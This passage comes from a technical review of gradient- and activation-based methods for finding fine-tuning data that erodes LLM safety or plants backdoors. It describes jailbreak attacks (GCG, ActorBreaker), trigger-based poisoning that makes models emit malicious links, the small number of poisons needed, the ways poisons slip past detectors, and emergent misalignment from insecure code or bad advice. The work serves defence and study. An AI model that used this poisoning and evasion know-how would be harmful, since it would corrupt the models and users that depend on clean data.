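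SimpleLoRIF leaves out the approximate inverse Hessian that LoRIF uses. In their ablation experiments, Reddy and colleagues varied the projection size, the number of layers, the number of tokens and the size of the model that computes the gradients. They didn't test whether leaving out the approximate inverse Hessian changes the ranking of the examples.

Those experiments led them to use only the last four transformer blocks (the stacked layers described in earlier sections). The backward pass can then stop early, which made the method about 12 times faster. The test behind this choice measured how well gradient similarity to the training data predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight added little. Because the test used math problems, the best blocks for safety could be different.

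SimpleLoRIF processed 939,343 examples in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs, or about 32 examples per GPU per second, using a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compute the gradients. If it covers all seven large weight matrices in each block, it stores 1,792 numbers per example, which comes to about 7 gigabytes for the whole dataset. Without the rank-1 step, it would need about 108 gigabytes.

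### SafeTulu

After a trial on insecure code, Reddy and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 3, a widely used open fine-tuning dataset and the source of those 939,343 examples. Their reference set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped these responses into clusters, scored each Tulu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, leaving a dataset called SafeTulu. Unlike the 2024 score, this one does not contrast unsafe responses with refusals.

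They compared it with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20%: at random, by the safety ratings of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 judge, and by the two-sided gradient score. The main test was GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimises the string until the model is more likely to comply. It needs access to the weights. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

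| Model | All data | Random | Judge | Two-sided gradients | SafeTulu | Cut from all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 10.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% | 7.7 points |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% | 7.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 4.7 points |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is a relative cut, from 47.7% to 37.0% in the Qwen model, or 10.7 percentage points. The relative cut is larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%, but that model was already hard to attack, and random removal lowered its rate by 2 points.

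The second attack, ActorBreaker, approaches a harmful goal through several turns of innocent-looking questions. SafeTulu again had the lowest rate for every model, with reductions of 6.7, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.0 points in the order of the table. These reductions are less certain. For example, the Qwen result without filtering has a standard error of 4.4 points.

SafeTulu models did about as well as the others on most capability tests. With SafeTulu, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on grade-school maths, compared with 68.5% with all the data, and 31.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 29.3%. The Qwen model's rise in instruction-following from 37.2% to 46.1% may not be due to SafeTulu's filtering, since random removal gave 45.2% and the unfiltered runs varied widely. The small models scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro and the medical test MedQA, so those results give little evidence of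 whether filtering affected their capabilities.

Refusing everything is not the main reason the models resisted attacks. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell slightly in the Qwen and Llama models and rose from 49.5% to 51.1% in Olmo.

### A weak opponent at 20%

The language-model judge was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it rated each example from 0 to 5, and ties at the cut-off were broken at random. Filtering with the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven Tulu 3 subsets, including maths, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues interpret the nearly constant rate across the maths subsets as a sign that a judge of content can't tell such examples apart. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the examples in the seven subsets scored 0, and the random draw removed about 15.5% of the zeros to fill the quota. In that case, the judge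 would have flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and most of the other removed examples would have been picked at random.

An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B with different removal fractions fits this explanation. The figures are GCG attack success rates.

| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

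At 5% and 10%, the gradient filter is ahead of the judge by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. Its lead grows at 20%, where the judge has no more examples to flag but gradients still provide a ranking. This is a real advantage for gradients, though a finer rating scale for the judge might reduce it.

Gradient filtering no longer helps when it removes 40% of the examples. Perhaps the filter has already removed the harmful examples and is now removing ones that support safety. A developer would have to train several models to find the point where removing more examples starts to reduce the benefit, and that point may differ in another dataset.

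### What the filter removed

Reddy and colleagues compared the wording of removed and kept examples within each subset. In NuminaMath, where a model solves problems by running Python code, the filter was 1.71 times as likely to remove examples with error messages from failed code as the subset's average example. In PersonaHub, it was 1.74 times as likely to remove requests to write a simple Python function. In the maths subsets, the filter tended to remove simple word problems and keep examples with explicit algebra.

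The researchers suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive, not established. For tool failures, the evidence is weaker than the ratio implies. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so it removed about 13% of the examples with error messages, less than the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. Simple word problems also stand out mainly against other maths, since the filter removed 19.4% of the subset modelled on grade-school problems, close to the 20% average.

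By contrast, the filter removed safety data at about twice the average rate. It removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two subsets meant to teach models to handle harmful requests. One removed example pairs a question about sharing non-consensual pornography with a plain refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request."

This refusal seems unlikely to teach a model to comply. It probably scores high because of its topic. The activations that enter a weight matrix reflect what the conversation is about, so a refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests tend to have similar $v$ factors. Only the $u$ factors can separate them, and without refusals in the reference set, the score can't cancel what the two have in common. A one-sided score like this can even reverse the ranking, as happened on Dolly in 2024.

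Topic can't be the whole explanation, though. The judge removed similar shares of the two safety subsets (32.8% and 44.3%) without making the models much safer, and topic doesn't explain why one maths subset lost more than twice as much as another. The two-sided filter, which should protect refusals, also did worse than SimpleLoRIF, but it differed in other ways, such as comparing each example with one average harmful gradient instead of many clusters. The removal rates also don't mean that 40% of the refusals were removed, because WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

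One useful experiment would be to put the removed refusals back into SafeTulu and train again. If attack success fell further, the filter had been discarding useful data. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool for building custom versions of SafeTulu, which should make this fairly easy. A second useful experiment would be to run SimpleLoRIF with the safe SafeRLHF responses subtracted.

### Filtering by activations

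Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, look for the same kind of data without computing gradients. They found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, a model's activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but shift towards compliance. Their filter measures how far each training example would push the activations in that direction.

They take 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the average activations of the refusals from those of the harmful answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is a compliance direction $v$. A training example with response $y'$ gets the score

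$$\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a response and $y$ is what the model would have written itself. Generating $y$ for every example would be slow, so the method uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. It works in the single layer where harmful answers and refusals separate best, which was layer 14 in two Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. These lie well before the last four blocks that SimpleLoRIF uses.

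(Another method has the same name. *DataShield* (2026), subtitled *Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*, can also mask only the risky segments of a response and train on the rest.)

Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned on the remainder. One rival was the two-sided gradient score from 2024. Another was *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), or LARF, which also compares activations with safe and unsafe references. These are attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests:

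| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Two-sided gradients | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

Both activation filters clearly beat the gradient filter, and both had a two-sided reference set, so this comparison is fairer than the one from 2024. But the gradient filter is an early method that uses ten tokens. Nobody has yet compared DataShield with SimpleLoRIF.

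The table leaves out Dolly for the other two models because the published results seem to contain copying errors. For example, the gradient filter's three scores for Llama 3 are identical to the unfiltered scores for Qwen2.5.

A further test by Zhang and colleagues complicates the claim that text filters cannot detect this kind of data. They fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked as riskiest. One method was Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. In four of six combinations of model and dataset, training on Llama Guard's selection weakened safety more, as measured by DirectHarm4, than training on the selection from the two-sided gradient score. A filter can pass an example as harmless and still rank it as riskier than others in the dataset. One of DataShield's top picks explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school.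 Gradients were better for selecting safe data, finding a safer 1,000 examples than Llama Guard in five of the six cases.

The methods also flag different kinds of data as dangerous. DataShield flags long answers to open-ended questions, such as brainstorming, and gives low scores to classification and to questions about a supplied passage. SimpleLoRIF tended to remove direct examples, and the removed examples were clearly shorter in six of eleven major subsets. The datasets, models and scores all differ, so both descriptions could be right. Length might also distort DataShield's results, because a model trained on one-line answers may respond too briefly for a judge to count the answer as harmful.

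### Loss gaps and gradients of activations

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs only safe examples as a reference. It learns a weight for every training example so that a model trained on the weighted data also fits the safe data well. To do this, it trains one copy of the model on the weighted fine-tuning data and the safe data, and another on only the fine-tuning data. If an example has a loss of 1.4 in the first copy and 1.0 in the second, fitting it conflicts with fitting the safe data, so the method lowers its weight.

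Because SEAL tracks this conflict while the weights change, it doesn't rely on a gradient from a single moment. In the two main models, its selections gave win rates on response quality 8.5 and 9.7 percentage points higher than random selections did. In the DataShield experiments, it beat the two-sided gradient filter but not the activation filters. Those results deserve some caution because SEAL's 1,000 riskiest and 1,000 safest examples have exactly the same attack success rate in 16 of 18 cases, which is very unlikely to be correct.

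SEAL is also slow. Ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples with an 8-billion-weight model took 40 hours on two GPUs, compared with 3.5 hours on one for the two-sided gradient score, half an hour for DataShield and ten minutes for LARF. At its reported speed, SimpleLoRIF would need about five minutes on one H100. Much of that speed comes from a faster GPU and a model less than a tenth the size, but computing time alone is no longer a good reason to avoid gradients.

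*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by Li and colleagues, combines the two kinds of signal in a method called representation gradient tracing. For each example, the method joins the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response into one vector. It then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for a harmful output.

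The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones. Of the 100 examples the method ranked highest, 98% to 100% were harmful, depending on the model. For LESS, the best of the methods based on weight gradients, the figure was 43% to 56%. But the planted examples were openly harmful, so a competent text filter could have found them too. Half of the vector also describes the prompt, which may be enough to recognise a dangerous request. The test shows that the method can match harmful outputs to harmful training data, but not whether it would find harmless-looking data, such as a list or a sum, that weakens safety.

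### When even the safest examples do damage

All these filters assume that most of the damage comes from a minority of examples. If nearly all the examples contributed, removing a fifth of them would help little. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports evidence for this possibility. It ranks harmless examples by gradient conflict, which is roughly how strongly training on an example works against safety. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict did less harm than using 100 random ones, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time in every condition.

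The 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples from 2024 had given only 3.8%. The two experiments used different harmful requests and may differ in other important ways, such as how strongly they changed the weights. DataShield's results fall in between. On Dolly, its filter lowered attack success in Llama 3.1 8B from 80.5% to 47.0%, but the rate was 11.0% before fine-tuning, so more than half of the damage came from examples the filter had passed.

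## Can gradients expose deliberately poisoned examples?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or edits training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of letters, a fixed sentence or a particular writing style. It otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Many poisoned examples have a wrong label or answer that a reviewer could notice, but checking labels doesn't expose clean-label poisons, which are labelled correctly.

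Gradient methods detect backdoors very well in published tests, much better than they detect the harmless-looking data described in the previous section. But the tests use poisoned examples that closely resemble one another and make up at least 1% of a small dataset.

### Outliers in activations

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start with an image classifier trained on the suspect data. For each class, they collect the activations $h_i$ of all images with that label, subtract the average $\bar h$ and find the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. An image's outlier score is

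$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Tran and colleagues remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images they expect, and train a new network on the rest. This works because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's chosen label, so the network learns to amplify it. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In the eight attacks they highlight, at most 7 of 500 poisoned images survived the filter. With 250 poisoned images, up to 57 survived. After retraining, the trigger worked barely more often than in a network trained on clean data.

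Rare poisons are harder to find this way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned and $\Delta$ is the gap between the average activations of poisoned and clean images, the poisons add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance in the direction of $\Delta$. When this is small compared with the ordinary variation among clean images, the direction $v$ may have nothing to do with the attack. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

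$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. With 10% poisons, the gap has to be 7.7 standard deviations, and with 1% it has to be 24. The method may still work below these values, but without the guarantee.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses k-means to divide the last-layer activations of each class into two groups. The network assigns a clean image to the class because it has the features of that class, and a poisoned image because it has the features of another class plus the trigger.

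*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, however, that k-means finds two groups even in clean data, and that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may leave clean and poisoned activations mixed together. These detectors also work much better when the poisons are mislabeled. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on poisons without wrong labels or visible triggers. Each test had 100 poisons among 800 images, and the detector could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisons.

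### Isolated gradients and small gradients

Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for outliers among gradients during training. An effective poison's gradient moves away from the gradients of its own class and towards the gradient of the test image the attacker wants the network to misclassify. The poisons' gradients also become very different from one another, so each poison is isolated after a few epochs, before the attack succeeds. Dropping isolated examples at that point removes the effective poisons and relatively little clean data, whereas dropping the examples with the highest loss removes more clean data and still misses effective poisons.

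Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trace a suspicious prediction back to the training examples behind it. Ordinary influence scores are poorly suited to this because they favour examples with large gradients. The model has usually learned the backdoor well, so the poisoned examples have small gradients.

Suppose a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.05 and a cosine of 0.9 with the gradient of the suspicious prediction, while the gradient of a difficult but unrelated clean example has length 2 and a cosine of 0.05. If the prediction's gradient has length 1, the dot products are 0.045 and 0.1, so the clean example appears more than twice as influential. Renormalized influence divides each example's gradient by its length, so the poisoned example scores 0.9 and the clean one 0.05. Hammoudeh and Lowd report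 that this often improves influence estimates by a factor of ten or more, even in settings without an attack.

They also use it to find the input an attacker is targeting. A targeted input stands out because a group of training examples has an exceptionally strong influence on it. Knowing the target can help investigators work out what the attacker wanted and who the attacker might be.

### GraCeFul: what the poisons have in common

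A language model that writes free text has no class labels by which to sort the examples. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, therefore compare all the examples at once. Their method, GraCeFul, runs before fine-tuning:

1. For each example, compute the gradient for the output matrix, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has about 131 million entries.
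2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, and keep the 1/64 of the values that belong to the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Cluster the results into two groups by cosine similarity and discard the smaller group.

The tests used question-answering data. The attacker poisons an example by adding a trigger to the question and appending a fixed sentence to the correct answer that invites the user to click a malicious link. The example's gradient then has one part from the answer and another from the fixed sentence, which all poisoned examples share. Suppose the shared part is twice as long as each answer part, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the gradients of two poisoned examples is then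 $2^2/(1^2+2^2)=0.8$, compared with 0 for two clean examples.

In a related explanation, Wu and colleagues describe a backdoor as a simple rule that maps many inputs to one response. They cite earlier evidence that networks learn such rules, especially their low-frequency part, faster than the real task.

It is unclear whether the cosine transform contributes much. In its standard form it leaves all dot products unchanged, so any benefit must come from discarding most of the values. The rows of the output matrix follow the numbering of the vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary, so a low frequency across those rows has no obvious meaning, and a random projection might work as well. Wu and colleagues compared different weight matrices and clustering algorithms, but they didn't test the same gradients without the transform.

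### GradSentry: how spread out a single gradient is

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example without comparing it with others. They take the gradient for the same output matrix, keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns, and compute the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_{16}$. These measure how strongly the gradient extends in each of 16 separate directions. The score is the spectral entropy:

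$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l},\qquad \bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction, 0.5 if four directions have equal shares and 1 if all 16 do. GradSentry discards examples that score above a threshold, which it sets in the valley between the two peaks in the distribution of scores. If there is no clear valley, it uses 0.7.

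Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B under the stealthiest of four attacks, which uses a Bible-like writing style as its trigger. The attack poisons a tenth of each dataset. Accuracy is the share of clean questions that the fine-tuned model answers with an exact match. All figures are percentages.

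| Dataset | GraCeFul, recall and F1 | GradSentry, recall and F1 | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, GraCeFul | Accuracy, GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89.7 and 94.6 | 100 and 71.1 | 42.7 | 39.5 | 41.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 and 100 | 100 and 99.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| CoQA | 99.0 and 99.5 | 100 and 99.7 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| NQ | 98.8 and 99.4 | 100 and 97.7 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.5 |

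The trigger produced the malicious sentence at least 99% of the time without a filter, and never with either filter. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but about 45% of the examples it removed from WebQA in this test were clean. GraCeFul missed roughly 35 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, evidently too few to install the backdoor.

The small differences in accuracy mean little. In another FreebaseQA test, GraCeFul removed exactly the poisoned examples and GradSentry removed the same ones plus about one clean example, yet the models trained on the remaining data scored 54.6% and 62.4%.

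GradSentry has a clearer advantage when the data contain no poisoned examples. In that case, it kept 97% of the examples on average, while GraCeFul, which always discards a cluster, kept 79%. On WebQA, GraCeFul discarded almost half of the clean data. When more than half of the examples were poisoned, GraCeFul's F1 fell to 50% or less, as expected, because it treats the smaller cluster as the poison. GradSentry's F1 averaged nearly 99%.

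Detection also depends on which weights the gradients come from. GradSentry worked about as well on some matrices in the last layer as on the output matrix, but with gradients from LoRA adapters its F1 was between 18% and 27%. (With a tenth of the data poisoned, flagging every example gives 18%.) The adapters had rank 4, so each gradient had at most four non-zero singular values from which to compute the entropy. Adapter gradients can still reveal poisoned examples. With GraCeFul's clustering, gradients from an adapter in the last layer stopped the attacks as reliably as those from the output matrix, but gradients from an adapter in the first layer failed to.

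### A simpler explanation, and a simpler detector

GradSentry may largely be measuring answer length. The gradient for the output matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one non-zero singular value. Clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, even a six-token answer can score at most $\log 6/\log 16=0.65$, below the fallback threshold of 0.7. The malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen tokens, enough to raise the maximum score to 1.

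Answer length would also explain the false alarms on WebQA if many of its answers are lists of several items. Zhao and colleagues could test whether the method is detecting length by adding clean examples with answers as long as the poisoned ones. In practice, a detector of long answers would flag much of an ordinary instruction dataset, because responses in such data often run to hundreds of tokens.

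The experiments also don't show that a defender needs gradients. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from the input, and the writing-style attack still worked more than 92% of the time against ONION. But ONION ignores the answers, and every poisoned answer ends with the same sentence and a malicious link. A search for repeated phrases would probably find these answers, and so would a language model asked to look for suspicious content.

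Attackers can also build poisons whose gradients resemble those of clean data. Zhao and colleagues tested one attack designed with knowledge of GradSentry, at two strengths on each of the four datasets, and still detected every poison. However, the attack kept the malicious sentence in its answers, and that sentence probably made the earlier poisons detectable. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only to this type of attack and leave stronger ones to future work.

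### A few hundred poisons among millions of documents

Attackers may be able to poison a model by controlling less than 1% of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more data for larger models. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

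In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. There too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may take more poisoned examples. Still, the result means a dataset can be dangerous even when the poisoned share is far below any share in the GraCeFul and GradSentry tests.

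Clustering is unlikely to find poisons that make up such a small share of the data. With $\varepsilon=0.0000016$, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require a gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations. GraCeFul would run into trouble before clustering, because principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, and so few poisons add almost no variance. Its two clusters would then reflect some larger division in the data, such as topic or format. K-means is no better suited to the task, since it already failed in GRIFT when the groups were very uneven in size.

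Scoring examples one at a time avoids this problem, and false alarms are tolerable if the goal is only to clean the data. If a dataset the size of Tulu 3 (939,343 examples) contained 250 poisons, GradSentry would wrongly remove between about 560 and 100,000 of the other examples, based on its false-alarm rates on clean data. Inspecting 100,000 examples to find 250 poisons would be impractical, but a developer could discard them all. Reddy and colleagues discarded a fifth of Tulu 3 with little loss of capability.

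Choosing the threshold would be harder because the scores would not form a second peak with so few poisoned examples. GradSentry would then fall back on a threshold of 0.7, but the best thresholds in its own tests ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the model and dataset.

Compute is another obstacle to screening pretraining data. The gradient for the output matrix requires a full forward pass, so screening the whole dataset with a model the same size as the one being trained would add about a third to the compute needed for training. A smaller model could reduce this.

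### Misaligned data without a trigger

GraCeFul works only when poisoned examples share a large part of their gradients and clean examples outnumber them. Insecure code that causes emergent misalignment has no trigger and no fixed response, and each example contains a different program. If the part of the gradient that the examples share were 0.3 times as long as the part specific to each program, the cosine between two examples' gradients would be only $0.3^2/(1+0.3^2)=0.08$. The gradients of two programs on the same topic could easily have a higher cosine, so the clusters would probably follow topic. The standard experiment also has no clean majority, because every training example is insecure.

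Spectral entropy is unlikely to help either. An insecure program can be as long as a secure one and differ from it in only a few tokens, so there is little reason to expect its gradient to spread over more directions. The same is true of the harmless-looking lists and sums that weaken safety. Reward hacks that use a planted hint are more like a backdoor, since the hint resembles a trigger, but the hacked answers still differ from problem to problem.

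Another problem is that GraCeFul and GradSentry compute their gradients before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the bad behaviour. These gradients are enough to detect poisoned examples that repeat an unusual sentence, but the Mistral model that Reddy and colleagues studied showed no signal for insecure code until after fine-tuning.

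## Can gradients pick out the examples that cause broad misalignment?

A detector can tell insecure code from secure code without identifying which programs make a model misaligned. Researchers can measure how well it separates the two with labels and an AUC, but to test whether the flagged examples cause the misalignment, they have to retrain the model without them and see whether it behaves better. Even when a dataset contains only bad advice, so that a detector has no classes to separate, some examples may contribute much more to the misalignment than others.

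### Insecure code and harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could separate 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 closely matched secure ones, all taken from the original study of emergent misalignment. They used two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming, had Claude 5 Opus review the answers, and kept only the clearly misaligned ones as the reference set. Each program's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers, computed with SimpleLoRIF's compressed gradients.

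They repeated the test with both models as they were before the insecure-code training and also swapped the harmful answers between models. The table gives the AUC for ranking insecure programs above secure ones.

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
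| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

A score with an AUC far below 0.5 still contains information. At 0.247, the secure program scores higher in about three of every four pairs, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.753. But nobody would know to reverse it without labels. A filter that removed the highest-scoring programs would mostly discard secure code and leave the dataset more dangerous.

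The reversal also suggests that the score depends on something besides harm. The order flips even though both sets of reference answers are misaligned and the programs and the model are the same. Perhaps the two models' answers differ in length or style, and one set happens to resemble the secure code. Such differences could also explain the values before training. With 6,000 programs of each kind, chance would typically move the AUC by only about 0.005, so 0.431 and 0.552 are both too far from 0.5 to be due to chance.

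Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears only after the model has become misaligned. This conclusion fits the Mistral results much better than the Qwen results, where the AUC rose by only 0.05. In a separate comparison of Qwen models not trained on insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 with 14 billion, almost as high as in the misaligned 32-billion-weight model.

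Even the Mistral result, an AUC of 0.865, may partly measure whether the model had seen a program before rather than whether the program is harmful. The misaligned Qwen model was trained on the insecure programs but not on the secure ones, and presumably so was the Mistral model, which is a reproduction. A model usually has a lower loss on examples it has already seen, which changes their gradients. Testing insecure programs from outside the training set would check this explanation. Another useful control would be to use harmless answers from the same misaligned model as the reference set, because insecure programs should not be especially similar to those.

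(The SafeTulu filter worked with gradients from an ordinary small Qwen model that nobody had made misaligned. Reddy and colleagues suggest that it relies on a more general signal, whereas the link from insecure code to harmful answers is indirect and depends more on the particular model.)

### Finding the most damaging advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit EleutherAI tested the causal claim by retraining models. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Each experiment trained a model, usually the open model OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples from one dataset. The researchers then asked the model 44 questions, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil, and sampled ten answers to each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rated every answer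 from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. Before training, Qwen rated more than 95% of answers as aligned. After training on the career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

The answers also supply the reference gradient. Let $c_{ij}$ be the model's $j$-th answer to question $x_i$, $s_{ij}$ its rating and $\bar s_i$ the average rating for that question. Apart from scaling, the reference gradient is

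$$q=\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\bar s_i-s_{ij})\,\nabla L(c_{ij}\mid x_i,\theta).$$

If a question's answers average 5, an answer rated 1 gets a weight of 4 and an answer rated 9 gets a weight of −4. If all ten answers get the same rating, the question contributes nothing. By the first-order formula, training on an example whose gradient has a positive dot product with $q$ makes the misaligned answers more likely relative to the aligned ones. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English or giving advice, tend to cancel out in $q$, but they don't cancel out with SafeTulu's one-sided reference set.

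Paulo and colleagues compared two ways of scoring examples against $q$. The first randomly projects the gradients of the LoRA adapters at the end of training and takes the cosine between them. The second is an influence function that uses EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The exact Hessian, a table of curvatures, would have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. EK-FAC approximates it from two tables with about 34 million entries in total, one describing how the matrix's inputs vary together and the other how the error signals at its output vary together. It then corrects the estimated curvature along the directions given by the two tables.

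As a text-based rival they used WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses. It labels every piece of bad advice in these datasets unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its underlying probabilities. For each test they removed a fifth of the data and trained 12 new models, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. These are the results for career advice, with influence computed by EK-FAC:

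| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost no change |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The repeated runs matter because the effects are small. With 440 answers from one model, sampling error alone is about 2.4 percentage points, so a single run could easily miss a drop of 5 points. Averaging over 12 runs reduces that error to about 0.7 points. The gap between the effects of removing the most and the least influential examples also appeared in the other two datasets. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the plain cosine.

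As a defence, though, removing 1,180 examples achieves little. It only reduces misbehaviour from 45% to 40%, because the remaining bad advice still teaches the model to misbehave. Removing the least influential fifth increased misbehaviour by more than that, possibly because the milder answers were diluting the worse ones. One of the least influential answers recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but not outrageous. One of the most influential tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

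A reader could notice this difference, so text-based methods could detect at least some of the signal. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did. They accept that a better text-based measure of harm may exist. They didn't report asking a strong model to compare examples directly and choose the one more likely to cause misalignment.

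Two simpler measures, an example's length and its training loss, predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it. Repeating some of the remaining data so that every model took the same number of training steps also made almost no difference to the results. But some of the effect comes from how well the model learns the bad advice itself. Training only on the least influential fifth of the examples reduced the rate of bad answers within the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%.

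### Influence across the whole ranking

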